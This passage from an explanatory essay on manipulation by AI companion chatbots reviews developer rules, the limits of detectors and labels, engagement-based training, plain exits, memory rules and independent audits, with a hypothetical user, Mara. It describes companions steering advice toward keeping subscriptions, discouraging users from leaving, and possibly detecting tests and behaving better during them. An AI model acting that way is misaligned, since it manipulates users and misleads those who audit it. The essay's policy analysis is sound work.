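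Developers also publish their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, tells the model not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. The December 2025 version counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, which would cover the omission of boredom from Mara's advice. The document also tells the model to support users' ties to other people, even if they see it as a companion. The rule about agendas most directly concerns the model's own aims, but Mara's problem may come from an aim that the operator gave the model.

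Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) is more explicit about operators. They may restrict what the model does but may not turn it against users' interests, for example by having it create false urgency or exploit users' emotions. The model may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if the model is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, which is close to Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so a user can still ask for a deceitful character in a story.

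The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. Models that reach the threshold need stronger safeguards. The threshold is useful for detecting dangerous capabilities, but a companion that causes individual users to lose a job or some sleep could remain far below it.

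OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are stricter than most of the laws because they forbid manipulative methods whether or not they cause significant harm. But the companies write, interpret and revise these rules themselves. OpenAI's rules already forbade sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A company that builds its companion on a freely downloadable model may not be bound by any such rules.

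### Why manipulation is hard to detect

A reviewer can seldom tell from a reply alone whether it is manipulative, because a balanced companion could write the same words on another day. To recognise that the advice Mara received is one-sided, a reviewer needs to know that she is bored at work, which is recorded in the stored notes rather than the reply.

Warnings from automated detectors are also less reliable when manipulation is rare. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies when their model had no goal to promote. If a real service had the same rate, a detector that correctly classified 95% of replies with cues and 95% of those without would correctly flag about 180 of 10,000 replies and wrongly flag about 490. Nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Detectors are therefore more useful for comparing versions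 of a companion than for judging one reply.

### Labels and disclosure

A label can stop people from mistaking an AI system for a human, but it does much less to limit the influence of a system they already know is artificial. The strongest direct evidence comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, which reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

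Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown the human label. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. This effect differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

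The experiment could have missed an effect of a point or so, but it makes a large protective effect unlikely for messages of this kind. It used factual arguments on subjects few people had firm opinions about, and its label described the AI model as an expert, which may have made it more credible. A label might weaken the appeal of a personal story more. But Mara already knows who writes her songs, so she would learn nothing new from New York's notice every three hours.

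Disclosing the company's commercial aim would probably help her more, as the writing experiments suggest. A useful disclosure would appear with the advice and be specific, such as "We earn more if you stay subscribed, and this move could affect that."

Even when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people may not know how far to discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers disclosed this, they gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. A model may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but a company could use disclosure as an excuse to leave a biased companion unchanged. A company also cannot disclose an aim that a companion acquired in training without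 the company's knowledge.

### Training without a reward for engagement

The most important safeguard against unplanned manipulation is probably for developers to stop rewarding companions for longer conversations and subscription renewals. This removes one source of the manipulation before the companion writes anything, so users don't have to notice or resist it.

A thorough rule would cover thumbs-up ratings and the company's choice of which finished version of the companion to release, as well as engagement. If the rule covered only engagement, the other two could bring the same pressure back. It would also give some weight to balanced advice that users dislike at first.

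Such a rule would not stop an operator from adding a hidden instruction. Outsiders would also find it difficult to check compliance, because two models can produce similar replies after very different training. China's ban on making dependence a goal of the service is a start, but the country's list of points for safety assessments doesn't specifically include reward signals, so regulators would need to ask for them.

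### Plain exits and limits on memory

In a plain exit, the companion accepts the user's goodbye and stops. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that he studied goodbyes because they clearly show that a user wants to leave. This clarity also makes the companion's response easy to regulate. Inspectors can say goodbye to a companion several hundred times and count how often it tries to keep them from leaving, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

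Users would lose very little under this rule. It needs an exception for danger, since a suicidal user may also say goodbye, and a companion should then offer help. The rule would not affect advice or songs earlier in the conversation. The companion could also offer Mara one more verse just before she says she is going to bed, so the rule should be part of a wider check on attempts to prolong conversations.

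Limits on memory are meant to keep a companion from using what a person has confided to work out how to persuade them. But the limits would make its advice worse. For example, it could no longer remind Mara of her months of boredom.

A better rule would limit what a company can do with a companion's memory. Mara could see the notes that shaped a reply and delete any of them, and the company could not use them to discourage her from cancelling. China already requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history, and to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from it. But if Mara kept a note, neither requirement would stop a companion from using it to discourage her from cancelling, so a rule against that use would still be necessary.

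### Independent testing

Independent tests can reveal a pattern that no single user could see. Testers could create 1,000 simulated users with the same job offer, doubts and boredom at work. Half would mention that they plan to keep their subscription after moving, and half that they plan to cancel it. Since nothing else differs, a fair companion should give both groups similar advice about the job.

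Suppose the companion mentions the boredom to 80% of those who will stay subscribed but to only 50% of those who will cancel. With 500 users in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points, so this 30-point difference would be good evidence of steering, even if every sentence was true. The method would work whether the steering came from an instruction or from training, and testers could use it on songs by counting which details the lyrics include.

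The test's main weakness is that simulated users lack the long history with the companion that a real user may have after a year. A model might also detect the test and behave better during it, and an operator can change the model's instructions the next day. Testers therefore need the real instructions, notice of major changes, and the results of the company's own experiments on users. They would also need some conversations from long-term users who consent, with protection for their privacy. A test like this would be more likely than another notice to reveal advice like Mara's, but none of the four jurisdictions' companion rules requires one.

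### What over-strict limits would cost

The New York bill for minors is very broad. It would bar a companion from suggesting that it is a fictional character who is human or has human emotions. Taken literally, that would stop a sixteen-year-old from rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot as Juliet. The bill would also stop the chatbot from using what she said on Monday about her dog's death to write a song she asked for on Wednesday. Legislators may reasonably accept these losses to protect children from attachment to a machine, but the case for imposing them on adults is much weaker.

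Advice would also get worse. A ban on appeals to emotion could make a companion avoid telling a user with chest pains that she should be worried. A company that feared fines for influencing decisions might give every user the same cautious list of pros and cons, which would protect the company more than the user. Such a list would not help Mara notice that she has been bored for months.

A narrower rule would forbid a company from using advice or art to influence a user's decision for its own profit. The companion could still write Mara the saddest possible song about leaving home if she asked for it, but the company could not let its interest in her subscription influence the lyrics.
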